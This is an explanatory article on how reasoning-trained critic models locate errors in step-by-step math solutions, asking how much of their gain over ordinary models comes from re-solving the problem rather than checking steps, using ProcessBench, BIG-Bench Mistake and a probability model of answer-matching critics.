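# How much reasoning critics' error-finding gains come from re-solving the problem

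## What critics of reasoning do, and two ways they find an error

Language models usually solve a mathematical problem by writing out short steps that end in an answer. A critic is a model that judges a solution written by another model, called the generator. Developers use critics to pick the best of several candidate solutions and to reward good steps while training a generator. They also hope to use critics for scalable oversight, which means supervising work that people struggle to check themselves. A good critic would be most useful there, because nobody has the right answer to compare against.

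Ordinary language models are poor critics, but reasoning-trained models are much better. Developers train these models to write a long chain of thought before they answer, usually by reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that turn out right. The improvement could plausibly come from solving the problem and comparing answers, or from checking each step directly. Either method would work on easy problems, but the first doesn't help when the critic cannot solve the problem, so it matters which one produces the improvement.

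### Verdicts and locations

Some critics only give a verdict on whether a solution is correct. Others have to locate the error by naming the earliest wrong step. Localisation is much harder to get right by guessing. A coin toss gets half of all verdicts right on a balanced set, while a random guess at the first wrong step of a nine-step solution is right about one time in nine. Localisation is also more useful to anyone who has to repair the solution.

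*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known test of localisation. Each of its 3,400 cases pairs a problem with a step-by-step solution produced by one of twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families. The problems come from the test sets of four public collections, with 400 from GSM8K (grade-school arithmetic) and 1,000 each from MATH (competition problems), OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH (both mostly Olympiad level). The critic has to return the number of the earliest wrong step, or −1 if every step is right.

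In one example, the problem is to find the whole number n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. The generator correctly reduced 568° to 208°. It then claimed that cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which has the wrong sign, and got n = 28 instead of 152. The label is 2 because steps are counted from zero and the false identity is in the third step.

The target is only the earliest error because, unlike that error, later steps may be neither clearly correct nor clearly incorrect. Suppose a step computes x = 2 when x should be 3. Later steps may then follow the rules of algebra while using the wrong value.

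People with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics labeled the solutions in ProcessBench. Zheng and colleagues kept a solution only if three annotators, out of at most five, agreed on its label, and they discarded about 30% for lack of agreement. The annotators only had to inspect steps, but they became slow and hesitant whenever they weren't sure how to solve the problem, so the researchers gave them correct reference solutions. Even experts, it seems, are uncomfortable checking steps without a solution to refer to. Critic models are tested on ProcessBench without reference solutions.

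The score is an F1, though not quite the usual one. Let *a* be the share of flawed solutions for which the critic names exactly the labelled step, and *b* the share of correct solutions that it accepts. Then

F1 = 2ab / (a + b),

the harmonic mean of the two, which stays low if either is low. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small coding model, accepted every correct GSM8K solution and found the error in 7.7% of the flawed ones. An ordinary average would give it 54. Its F1 is 14.3. Note also that *a* is stricter than a rejection rate. A critic that rightly suspects a solution but blames the wrong step gets nothing for it.

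### The gain on ProcessBench

These are the 2024 results for two ordinary critics and two reasoning-trained ones. All four had to locate the error, and the average is the plain mean over the four sets.

| Critic | Reasoning-trained? | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | no | 76.2 | 61.8 | 54.6 | 52.2 | 61.2 |
| GPT-4o | no | 79.2 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 53.5 | 61.9 |
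| QwQ-32B-Preview | yes | 88.0 | 78.7 | 57.8 | 61.3 | 71.5 |
| o1-mini | yes | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |

OpenAI's o1-mini beat GPT-4o by 26 points, and its lead grew as the problems got harder, from 14 points on GSM8K to nearly 36 on OlympiadBench. On Omni-MATH, o1-mini and Qwen2.5-72B, an ordinary critic, accepted nearly the same share of correct solutions (91.7% and 90.9%). On flawed solutions, o1-mini named the right step 74.8% of the time, compared with 36.6% for Qwen2.5-72B. Nearly all of o1-mini's gain over Qwen2.5-72B therefore comes from finding errors that Qwen2.5-72B missed.

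QwQ-32B-Preview, an early open reasoning model, is a less clear case. On OlympiadBench it located far more errors than Qwen2.5-72B (61.4% against 38.7%), but it accepted only 54.6% of the correct solutions, while Qwen2.5-72B accepted 92.6%. Both models' scores in the table come from a majority vote over eight attempts. With a single attempt each under greedy decoding (the model takes its most likely next word every time), QwQ-32B-Preview averages 49.1 and Qwen2.5-72B averages 58.5, so QwQ-32B-Preview came out ahead only with voting.

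These scores are now out of date. *Scaling Evaluation-time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025) reports 75.5 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and 74.5 for QwQ-32B, the successor to the preview, against the same 61.2 for Qwen2.5-72B. Both of these newer open reasoning models scored higher when they judged each step separately (78.6 and 79.3), and higher still when this was combined with a vote over repeated judgements (82.8 and 82.0). In *GPRM*, Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained small models specifically to judge steps, and these scored 74.3 and 75.8. The top score in their table is still o1-mini's 87.9, reprinted from 2024, but o1-mini and GPT-4o are the only proprietary models in the ProcessBench half, so the table doesn't show what the strongest models of 2026 can do.

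The gain apparently doesn't come just from bigger or better base models. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, an ordinary model, scores 19.9 on ProcessBench. DeepSeek trained a Qwen maths model of the same size to imitate the long chains of thought of its reasoning model R1, and *Scaling Evaluation-time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* reports a score of 54.5 for the result. *DeepCritic* (2025) reports F1 scores for the same distilled model that average about 61. This roughly seven-point disagreement is a good reason to ignore small differences between papers, but both figures are more than 34 points above the ordinary model's score.

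Reasoning critics gain a lot on short mathematical solutions, but it is unclear how far that gain extends. ProcessBench solutions are short and tidy, averaging five to nine steps. *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (2025) instead had critics look for errors in the long, rambling chains of thought that reasoning models write. There the ordinary model GPT-4o-mini scored 37.8, ahead of the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 (28.4) and o1-mini (19.9). These are F1 scores that combine precision and recall, so they can't be compared with ProcessBench's. *LSR-Ben* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied the ProcessBench task and metric to 3,595 solutions in science and logic, and found that critics of all sorts were markedly worse at locating errors there.

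### The finding that models could not find errors

The second benchmark, BIG-Bench Mistake, is older and its problems are easier, which made the early results look worse. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) collected 2,186 solutions that Google's PaLM 2 had written for five puzzle-like tasks, and marked the first logical mistake in each. The tasks are sorting words alphabetically, tracking objects as people swap them, ordering items from clues, multistep arithmetic, and closing a string of brackets in the right order (Dyck languages). None of the tasks takes expertise, and on the four that people annotated, annotators without special training agreed almost perfectly.

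The models still did badly. GPT-4, the best of five ordinary models, located the first mistake (or correctly reported that there was none) in 52.87% of cases, even with a separate yes-or-no question about every step. Its verdicts on the final answers were hardly better. If any reported mistake counts as a verdict of "wrong answer", GPT-4 had a weighted F1 between 81 and 85 on word sorting. A critic that always says "wrong" would score 78, because 85% of the solutions in the set had wrong answers. When told where the mistake was, the models could often fix it.

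Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, ran the same localisation test on reasoning-trained models. The table shows some of their results alongside GPT-4's from 2023, as the percentage of solutions for which the critic gave exactly the right location. The two Qwen3 models are the same size, but only the Thinking version is reasoning-trained. OpenAI's o3 is also a reasoning model.

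| Task | GPT-4, one question per solution | GPT-4, best of three prompts | Qwen3-30B Instruct | Qwen3-30B Thinking | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 35.0 | 44.3 | 2.8 | 50.8 | 64.3 |
| Tracking objects | 62.3 | 90.7 | 82.9 | 83.8 | 92.0 |
| Logical deduction | 40.7 | 67.7 | 57.2 | 76.8 | 82.7 |
| Multistep arithmetic | 44.0 | 44.0 | 76.0 | 76.4 | 91.0 |
| Dyck languages | 17.1 | 44.3 | 15.2 | 38.1 | 88.7 |

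The 2023 claim is clearly out of date, since o3 scored 88.7 on Dyck languages, where GPT-4 had scored 17.1. But the retest somewhat overstates the gain, because von Recum and colleagues compared against GPT-4's scores from a single question about the whole solution, which was its weakest set-up overall. GPT-4 did much better on most tasks with step-by-step questions, and on tracking objects, where it reasoned aloud about each step, it had already reached 90.7 in 2023. GPT-4 also saw worked examples while the reasoning models saw none, which, if anything, makes the newer scores more impressive.

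The Qwen3 pair is probably the fairest comparison in the table. Reasoning training raised the word sorting score from 2.8 to 50.8 but barely changed the scores for tracking objects and arithmetic, where the ordinary model was already doing well. Some reasoning-trained models scored below the old baseline, GPT-4. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, for example, scored 25.0% on logical deduction, lower than both of GPT-4's figures.

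### One wrong sum, two ways to catch it

Take a problem small enough to do by hand. What is the sum of the multiples of 3 up to 100? A generator answers in three steps:

1. There are 34 multiples of 3 up to 100.
2. They run from 3 to 99, so their average is 51.
3. The sum is 34 × 51 = 1734.

A critic can re-solve the problem. The multiples run from 3 × 1 to 3 × 33, so there are 33 of them, and their sum is 33 × 51 = 1683, not 1734. The critic can now say confidently that the solution is wrong, but it can't tell which step is at fault just by comparing the answers. On ProcessBench, it would still have to give the index of that step.

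Or the critic can check the steps. If there were 34 multiples of 3 up to 100, the largest would be at least 3 × 34 = 102, which is more than 100. So the first step is false. The critic now has a verdict and a location without having computed the sum. Steps 2 and 3 would have passed, because the average of the multiples of 3 from 3 to 99 is 51, and 34 × 51 is 1734. The last line multiplies correctly but uses the wrong count, which is the situation the earliest-error rule exists for.

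Each method can fail where the other works. If the critic makes the same mistake while re-solving, it also counts 34 multiples, gets 1734 and accepts the answer. If it checks the steps carelessly, it may accept "34 multiples" because 100 / 3 is a bit over 33, though an independent total of 1683 would have exposed the error.

In practice the two routes overlap. A critic that re-solves the problem by the same method will write down 33 at some point, and can find the bad step by comparing it with the generator's 34. If it instead computed 3 × (1 + 2 + … + 33) = 3 × 561, it would have no average of 51 to compare with the second step, and matching the two solutions would take more work. Even a mismatch between the final answers helps the critic locate the error, because the critic then knows there is one to look for. Step checking can also involve some solving, as when the critic recounts the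 multiples to test step 1. That still counts as step checking here, since the critic tests one step against the problem and does not derive the whole answer.

ProcessBench includes an example of the second route, QwQ-32B-Preview's critique of the cosine solution above. The model went through the paragraphs in order, stopped at cos θ = cos(180° − θ), and tried it with θ = 30°. The two sides had opposite signs, so it identified paragraph 2 as the location of the error without ever working out that n is 152. This is a single critique that the researchers picked as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often critics behave like this.

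### What it would mean for the gain to come from re-solving

"How much of the gain comes from re-solving?" sounds like a question about what critics do. It is better to treat it as a question about what would happen if they couldn't. Take a reasoning-trained critic, stop it from using any solution of its own, and see how far its advantage over an ordinary critic shrinks. In symbols, the share of the gain that depends on re-solving is

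(S_full − S_blocked) / (S_full − S_ordinary),

where S_full is the reasoning-trained critic's normal score, S_blocked is its score without a solution of its own, and S_ordinary is the ordinary critic's score. With o1-mini at 87.9 and GPT-4o at 61.9, the denominator is 26 points. If a blocked o1-mini scored 74.9 (a number invented for the illustration), it would have lost 13 of them, and the share would be one half.

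A critic may re-solve the problem every time, and the share of its error-finding gains that comes from re-solving may still be close to zero. In the example of the sum, a critic that both re-solved the problem and checked step 1 would still find the error without its own answer of 1683, because the check on step 1 is enough. So the fact that a critic writes out its own solution does not show that the solution helped it find the error.

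The share of the gain that comes from re-solving may also differ between verdicts and localisation. One would expect it to be larger for verdicts, because a mismatch between the critic's final answer and the solution's is enough for a verdict but only a start on locating the error. Studies of yes-or-no verdicts by ordinary models can therefore mislead about reasoning-trained models that have to find the faulty step, and much of the available evidence comes from such studies.

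Researchers also cannot cleanly remove a model's ability to solve a problem. A critic told not to solve the problem may do so anyway. It may also be able to give the answer without writing a derivation, especially if the problem comes from a public collection that could be in its training data. Researchers therefore have to estimate indirectly how well a critic would find errors if it could not solve the problem.

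Some researchers read what critics write and count how often they re-solve the problem. Others test whether better solvers make better critics, or compare one critic's accuracy on problems it can and can't solve. The most direct experiments give the critic a solution, or make it write one first, and measure what changes. Flawed solutions with correct final answers are also useful, because comparing answers cannot reveal their flaws. Basic probability theory gives the score a critic could reach by re-solving alone.

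## What a critic could achieve by re-solving alone

In *Competence, Not Accuracy*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) modeled a critic that only solves the problem itself and compares answers. Using three assumptions and a little probability, they worked out how well such a critic could tell correct solutions from wrong ones. They were studying systems that improve an AI agent by rewriting its instructions and keeping each rewrite only if the agent's test score goes up. Those systems need problems with known answers, and they wanted to know when a reference-free critic could replace the answer key. Their critics score answers and don't have to locate a wrong step, so the model covers only judgments of whether an answer is correct.

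### A critic that marks by its own answer

Suppose a problem has k possible answers and exactly one is right. A multiple-choice question with four options has k = 4, and a free-text question has, near enough, infinitely many. Chen and colleagues assume that:

1. The critic works out its own answer independently of the one it is judging. Its answer is right with probability c, the critic's competence.
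2. If the critic's answer is wrong, it is equally likely to be any of the k − 1 wrong answers.
3. The critic accepts the solution if the two answers match and rejects it otherwise.

If the solution is correct, the critic accepts it whenever its own answer is right, which happens with probability c. If the solution is wrong, the critic accepts it only if it reaches the same wrong answer. The critic answers wrongly with probability 1 − c, and a wrong answer matches the solution's with probability 1/(k − 1), so the critic accepts wrong solutions with probability (1 − c)/(k − 1).

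Chen and colleagues summarise the critic's performance with the AUC, which is the probability that the critic scores a randomly chosen correct solution above a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A perfect critic has an AUC of 1 and a coin toss has 0.5. Let A be the share of correct solutions that the critic accepts and W the share of wrong ones. A yes-or-no critic orders a pair properly if it accepts the correct solution and rejects the wrong one, with probability A(1 − W). It ties if it accepts both or rejects both. So

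AUC = A(1 − W) + ½[AW + (1 − A)(1 − W)] = ½(1 + A − W).

Putting in A = c and W = (1 − c)/(k − 1) gives

AUC = 1/2 + (ck − 1) / (2(k − 1)).

Suppose a critic solves 60% of problems and accepts a solution only when its answer matches the critic's own. With four options, it accepts 60% of correct solutions and 0.4/3, or 13.3%, of wrong ones, so its AUC is 0.733. With free-text answers, two independent wrong answers almost never match, so the critic rejects nearly every wrong solution and its AUC rises to 0.80, even though it is no better at solving the problems.

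Comparing answers helps much less with localisation. Suppose a critic solves 90% of free-text problems, and therefore accepts 90% of correct solutions and rejects all the flawed ones. If it then guesses which of nine steps is wrong, it will be right 11% of the time. Its ProcessBench F1 would be about 20, whereas o1-mini scored 87.9. If re-solving explains much of the gain in localisation, it must be because the critic can compare its whole derivation with the generator's, which this calculation leaves out.

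### Chance level and shared mistakes

The AUC is above 0.5 exactly when the critic's accuracy c is greater than 1/k, where k is the number of answer options. With four options, the threshold is 25%. A critic at that level accepts 25% of correct solutions and 0.75/3 = 25% of wrong ones, so its verdicts carry no information. Below the threshold, the critic does worse than chance. Adding random noise to the critic's scores pulls the AUC toward 0.5 but never across it. For free-text answers, the threshold is zero, so any accuracy above zero helps a little.

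Assuming that wrong answers scatter evenly overstates the critic's performance, because language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choice. If critic and generator make the same mistake that often when both are wrong, the 60% solver from the example accepts 0.4 × 0.6 = 24% of wrong solutions, and its AUC drops from 0.733 to 0.68. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports 87% agreement among failing models on a legal test, which would lower the AUC to about 0.63. On that test, a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, so polling several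 re-solving critics wouldn't necessarily help.

When a critic shares mistakes with the generator, it must still exceed the threshold, but that is no longer enough to ensure that it accepts correct solutions more often than wrong ones. A critic that solves 40% of four-option questions is well above the 25% threshold. But if it shares 70% of its wrong answers with the generator, it accepts 42% of wrong solutions and only 40% of correct ones.

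Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models agree more on their errors, even when they come from different companies. They then used one model's answers as the answer key for the others, which is what a re-solving critic does. Each critic overrated models less accurate than itself, because some of their wrong answers matched its own. It also underrated more accurate models, because it marked their right answers wrong when its own were wrong. This tested only right-or-wrong verdicts, and Kim and colleagues looked at factors such as developer, size and accuracy, but not reasoning training.

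The overlap persists in newer models. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) measured agreement on wrong answers among 38 models, including GPT-5.6, on ten benchmarks. Average agreement was 0.17 for pairs with the most structurally similar writing and 0.09 for pairs with the least, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum.

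Free-text answers don't remove the problem, since a generator and a critic that miscount the multiples of 3 in the same way will still agree on 1734. So 0.733 and 0.80 are better read as upper bounds on what a 60% solver would get by re-solving than as estimates.

### Easy and hard problems in one pool

The way researchers build the test can also make a critic look better than it is. Suppose half of the problems are easy and half are hard, all with free-text answers, and the generator and the critic each solve an easy problem 90% of the time and a hard one 10% of the time. The critic's AUC is (1 + 0.9)/2 = 0.95 among solutions to one easy problem and 0.55 among solutions to one hard problem, for an average of 0.75.

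Pooling all the solutions gives the same critic an AUC of 0.91. Nine out of ten correct solutions belong to easy problems, where the critic is good, so it accepts 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the correct solutions. It still rejects all the wrong ones.

A critic that never reads the solutions can do nearly as well. If it accepts everything on easy problems and rejects everything on hard ones, it accepts 90% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones, for a pooled AUC of 0.90. If solutions are compared only with others to the same problem, every pair is a tie, so its AUC is 0.5. Chen and colleagues prove more generally that anything a critic adds to its score because of the problem itself cancels out within that problem, since every solution gets the same addition. However, within-problem comparison needs problems with both correct and wrong solutions, and many datasets have only one solution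 per problem.

### How the model held up

Chen and colleagues tested the model on answers written by Claude Haiku, with Claude Sonnet as the main critic. Of these answers, 210 were to research mathematics questions (five options), 360 to factual questions (free text) and 198 to graduate-level science questions from GPQA-Diamond (four options). To measure competence, they had the critic solve the questions without seeing Haiku's answer, and counted a question as unsolved if the critic ran out of writing budget. All the critics scored answers, and none had to locate an error. The paper's remarks about long chains of thought suggest that Sonnet reasoned at length, but DeepSeek-V4-flash is the only critic explicitly described as a reasoning model.

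| Critic | Questions | Competence | Most the formula allows | Measured AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet | Research mathematics | 0.267 | 0.542 | 0.489 |
| Sonnet | Factual | 0.567 | 0.783 | 0.735 |
| Haiku | Factual | 0.633 | 0.817 | 0.634 |
| Sonnet | GPQA-Diamond | 0.626 | 0.751 | 0.735 (pooled) |
| Haiku | GPQA-Diamond | 0.540 | 0.694 | 0.794 (pooled) |

On research mathematics, Sonnet was barely better than guessing at solving problems and no better than chance at judging answers. On factual questions its verdicts were usable. Their pooled figure was 0.855, of which 0.12 came from mixing easy and hard questions. GPQA-Diamond had only one answer per question, so only a pooled figure is available for it.

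Four of the five measurements are below the ceiling, but this is only weak evidence that critics re-solve, because a critic that is bad for any reason will stay below it. The collapse on research mathematics is inconclusive too, because the steps there are also hard to check. A critic that clearly beats the ceiling would be more informative, and Haiku did so by 0.10 on GPQA-Diamond.

Chen and colleagues give two possible explanations for that. The first is pooling, but for a critic that marks by its own answers, their formula limits what pooling can add here to less than 0.03, given four options and 71% of the answers correct. The second is that Haiku solves problems better when it has an answer and the reasoning behind it in front of it than when it works alone. Its competence while judging would have to be about 0.69, compared with the 0.54 it showed alone. That is possible, though Haiku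 was judging a Haiku model's answers, and shared mistakes should have lowered its score. Haiku may also have been checking some of the reasoning, which their model assumes it does not do.

The same experiment with four open models gave similar results. On research mathematics they solved between 8% and 21% of the questions, with pooled AUCs from 0.31 to 0.57. On factual questions they solved 33% to 80%, with AUCs from 0.67 to 0.80. DeepSeek-V4-flash solved 73% of GPQA-Diamond and had an AUC of 0.76, but it solved 8% of the mathematics and had an AUC of 0.31. Chen and colleagues call the 0.31 near-random, but it is lower than the 0.375 that their formula gives for a critic that never finds the right answer, so shared mistakes may well have contributed. DeepSeek-V4-flash also ran out of budget on 75% of the mathematics questions, so the 8% is a lower bound on what it could solve.

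This model needs a good estimate of competence, and benchmark scores are likely to be too high. Sonnet's accuracy on GPQA-Diamond was 84.0% excluding the questions it never finished and 62.6% counting them as failures. On similar but less widely circulated questions it was 54.7%, which may mean that some of GPQA-Diamond was in its training data. Researchers who use the 84% figure will greatly overestimate what re-solving could achieve.

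### When checking is easier than solving

Chen and colleagues restrict the model to questions with a single right answer where the critic has no marking guide or outside evidence, so they do not claim that judging is always as hard as solving. Outside evidence can make a large difference. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) tested critics' verdicts on whether a text was faithful to its source. The best critic that saw only the text had a balanced accuracy (the mean of its accuracy on good and bad cases) of 0.587, while the worst critic that also saw the source got 0.775.

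The formula's main limitation is that a single quick local check can make judging a solution easier than solving the problem. The paper's examples are checking the units, a boundary case, or one step of a supplied proof. A critic on ProcessBench has a whole chain of steps to check this way. The formula therefore bounds only critics that judge solutions against their own answers, and a reasoning-trained critic that exceeds the bound is probably doing more than re-solving.

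For many problems, checking an answer is much easier than solving. To factor 8633 by trial division, you would have to try every prime up to the 24th, 89, but checking that 8633 = 89 × 97 takes one multiplication. Wei points out in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that Sudoku is similar, because filling in the grid takes many attempts and checking a full grid takes a glance at each row, column and box. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) argue more generally in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* that if a question has one right answer, anyone who can produce it can also check a proposed answer by comparing the two, while someone who can only check may have to go through an enormous number of candidates to find the right one.

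Checking an answer can be harder than producing one when there are many right answers. It is easy to produce two graphs with different structures by giving them different numbers of edges, but it can be very hard to tell whether two arbitrary graphs have the same structure. Wei gives the example of a new diet, which takes a moment to propose but years to test.

Unlike a completed Sudoku grid, most final answers in mathematics don't contain the evidence needed to check them. The obvious way to check that 1683 is the sum of the multiples of 3 up to 100 is to work out the sum. One would therefore expect critics to judge bare answers about as well as they solve problems. Chandak and colleagues found roughly this when they tested reasoning-trained Qwen3 models on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test across many subjects, and ordinary Qwen2.5 models on the hardest MATH problems. The models' accuracy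 at judging was close to their accuracy at answering freely, though the smaller models were worse at judging. But the comparison set a stricter standard for judging, because a model got credit for a question only if it accepted the right option and rejected every wrong one. The models also had no worked solutions to check.

Like the Sudoku grid, a worked solution can be easier to check than to produce. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) describes a solution as a path from the problem to the conclusion. The generator has to find a path, while the critic only has to check that each link in the given one holds. This is a good argument if the solution spells out its steps, each step depends only on the problem and the earlier steps, and the critic can do every individual inference. If a step reads "clearly the maximum is at x = 2", the critic has to solve a small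 problem to check it. If the solution skips the difficult part, checking it may amount to solving the original problem.

Even when a solution shows every step, checking it only saves the work of finding a method. Wei notes that checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them, and that following someone else's code can take as long as writing it. Grade-school word problems are mostly this kind of work, since the method is obvious and the errors are in carrying it out. Olympiad problems are hard mainly because the solver has to find the right idea, and a critic can read the generator's idea in the solution. So step checking should have its biggest advantage over re-solving on harder problems. o1-mini's lead over GPT-4o did grow with difficulty on ProcessBench, but it would also grow if o1-mini were just much better at solving hard problems.

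A model can learn to check without learning to solve. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025), researchers trained Pythia-1B, a small ordinary model, on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Given pairs of a valid and an invalid route, it learned to tell them apart without learning to produce valid ones. Judging a route is simple because every link is either in the network or not, while steps in a mathematical argument are rarely so easy to look up.

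Seeing a proposed answer can also help a critic that does re-solve. People often recognise a name that they couldn't recall, and *The Future of Facts* (2026) discusses the same gap in language models. In *Asking LLMs to Verify First is Almost Free Lunch*, Wu and Yao (2025) gave ordinary Qwen and Llama models a possible answer, told them that it might be wrong, and asked them to check it before solving the problem. Accuracy rose substantially when the suggested answer was correct. Wu and Yao conclude that verifying is easier than generating, but the effect could partly come from models going along with the suggestion, and the wrong suggestions used for mathematics ("1" and "2025") were easy to dismiss. They also justify the general claim by saying that most people believe P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find. That conjecture is about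 how computing time grows with problem size, so it gives little evidence about whether a language model can follow an Olympiad proof.

### Three critics on problems they cannot solve

The predicted results of re-solving and of checking steps differ most on problems that the critic fails to solve. Suppose three idealised critics each get a free-text problem wrong when they try it themselves. One re-solves the problem and compares answers, one checks the steps without working out an answer, and one accepts every solution.

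| Critic | Accepts correct solutions | Rejects wrong solutions | Names the wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-solver | never | almost always | only by luck |
| Step checker | depends on the steps | depends on the steps | depends on the steps |
| Accepts everything | always | never | never |

When the critic re-solves a problem and gets the wrong answer, it wrongly rejects every correct solution, because the answers disagree. It also rejects nearly all wrong solutions, missing only those with the same mistake. If it tries to locate the error by comparing its work with the generator's, it will point to the first step where they differ, which could be correct.

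Suppose the step checker wrongly objects to 2% of good steps. It then accepts an eight-step correct solution with probability 0.98⁸, or 85%. If a harder problem raises its rate of false objections to 10%, that probability falls to 43%. To locate an error in the fourth step, it has to accept the first three steps and then notice the error. With 2% false objections and a 70% chance of noticing the error, it succeeds 66% of the time. The critic's ability to solve the problem matters here only because problems that are hard to solve often have steps that are hard to check.

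On problems a critic can't solve, a high rejection rate on wrong solutions is therefore weak evidence of skill, since a re-solver would get close to 100% by rejecting everything. A high acceptance rate on correct solutions is equally weak evidence, since a critic that accepts everything gets 100%. Both critics have an AUC of 0.5 on these problems. With four answer options, the re-solver does worse. It accepts none of the correct solutions and a third of the wrong ones, for an AUC of 0.33. Only the step checker can beat chance, so the test is whether a critic accepts correct solutions more often than wrong ones on problems it can't solve. *Variation in Verification* (2025) reports that acceptance of correct solutions depends mainly on how hard the problem is, while detection of errors depends mainly on how capable the generator is, so the two rates need to be measured separately.

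Overall scores can't distinguish a critic that re-solves the problem from one that checks each step. QwQ-32B-Preview's low acceptance rate for correct solutions on OlympiadBench would be matched by either a pure re-solver that could solve 54.6% of the problems or a step checker that wrongly objected to 6.5% of good steps in nine-step solutions. Telling them apart requires comparing false rejections on problems the critic solves with those on problems it fails.

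It is hard to separate the problems a critic can solve from those it can't. Suppose a critic solves a certain problem 30% of the time. It will probably fail on a single try, and a researcher would then count the problem as one it can't solve. But if the critic re-solves the problem while judging, it will still get the right answer 30% of the time. It will accept 30% of correct solutions and almost no wrong ones, giving an AUC of 0.65, and it will seem to be checking steps when it is only re-solving the problem. Testing the critic several times on each problem reduces this error, but it can't rule out that the critic solves problems better when it can see someone else's solution.

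## What critics' written reasoning shows

One way to find out whether reasoning-trained critics re-solve the problem is to read their chains of thought, or traces. Several research groups have noticed critics solving the problem when they were supposed to judge a solution, but the groups say little about how often this happens. Experiments on models' own reasoning also suggest that a trace is an unreliable record of how a model reached its answer.

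### Critics that solve the problem instead

*Process Reward Models That Think* (Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tested four reasoning-trained models as critics: QwQ-32B-Preview and three smaller Qwen models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1. The critics judged solutions from the OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH parts of ProcessBench. They were instructed to comment on every step, then give a yes or no on the whole solution. Khalifa and colleagues scored only the yes or no, so their results don't show how well the critics located errors.

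Many critiques contained no usable verdict. The 14-billion-parameter model gave none for 13% of the OlympiadBench solutions and 19% of the Omni-MATH ones, and the smallest model gave none more than half the time. Some critics tried to solve the problem from scratch and ended with something other than a yes or no. Khalifa and colleagues think this tendency to solve the problem probably comes from the models' training. Other critics reached the length limit before finishing or got stuck repeating themselves.

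Khalifa and colleagues don't count how many critiques failed for each reason, so the share of unusable critiques doesn't measure how often critics re-solved the problem. That share includes loops unrelated to re-solving. It also leaves out critiques in which the critic solved the problem, compared answers and then gave a proper yes or no, which is the kind of re-solving that could explain good verdicts.

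Trace length is also hard to interpret. Khalifa and colleagues measured it in tokens (words or pieces of words). The 14B model's accurate traces were mostly under 3,000 tokens. Its inaccurate ones were spread more evenly, with a sharp peak between 7,000 and 8,000, probably because many of them hit a length limit of about 8,000. Hard problems would make traces both longer and less accurate whatever the critic was doing, so these lengths are weak evidence that short traces check steps and long ones re-solve the problem.

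In one of the printed failures, re-solving the problem did harm. The problem was to find the exact value of the endless fraction 1 + 1/(1 + 2/(1 + 1/(1 + 2/(1 + …)))), which is √2, or about 1.414. The 14B critic objected to step 6, where the generator had multiplied out a bracket wrongly. The objection was correct, since at x = √2 the two sides of the generator's equation are about 3.41 and 4.83. After finding this error, the critic calculated the fraction numerically as a check and got 2.414. That is the value of the fraction's inner part, so it had probably started in the wrong place. Its own algebra had given √2, and it kept returning to the conflict between the two numbers without resolving it.

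In another published example of a failure, QwQ-32B-Preview was going through a solution step by step when it began repeating a garbled version of the problem statement. Nothing in that trace looks like re-solving the problem.

### What fine-tuning changed

Khalifa and colleagues then fine-tuned the four critics on 1,000 traces. QwQ-32B-Preview generated these traces while judging solutions from PRM800K, a dataset in which people had marked every step as right or wrong. The researchers kept a trace only if it labelled each step in the requested format, matched the human label on every step, and was at most 4,096 tokens long. The kept traces averaged about 1,000 tokens.

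The table gives F1 scores for verdicts, with the share of unusable critiques in brackets. Random guessing would score 39.1 on OlympiadBench and 32.7 on Omni-MATH.

| Critic | OlympiadBench, before | OlympiadBench, after | Omni-MATH, before | Omni-MATH, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 5.0 (51.4%) | 76.3 (1.4%) | 5.4 (55.1%) | 75.7 (2.4%) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 44.8 (18.2%) | 73.4 (1.1%) | 45.7 (20.9%) | 74.0 (1.4%) |
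| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 72.8 (13.3%) | 87.3 (2.3%) | 67.8 (18.6%) | 85.7 (2.3%) |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 50.6 (7.9%) | 73.1 (15.1%) | 55.5 (10.9%) | 73.2 (7.9%) |

Part of the gain came from critics finishing and giving a usable verdict more often. If we roughly treat the F1 score as a success rate and count every unusable critique as a failure, the 14B model before fine-tuning succeeded on 84% (72.8 / 86.7) of the OlympiadBench critiques that had a usable verdict. If fine-tuning had only reduced the unusable share to 2.3%, the score would have risen to about 82. It rose to 87.3, so about 9 of the 14.5 points could have come from more usable verdicts and the other 5 from better judgement.

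QwQ-32B-Preview's score on OlympiadBench rose by 22.5 points while its share of unusable critiques nearly doubled, so an increase in usable output can't explain the gain. On Omni-MATH, the table shows the unusable share falling slightly from 10.9% before fine-tuning, but the paper elsewhere gives that starting share as 3.2%, which would mean the share rose there too.

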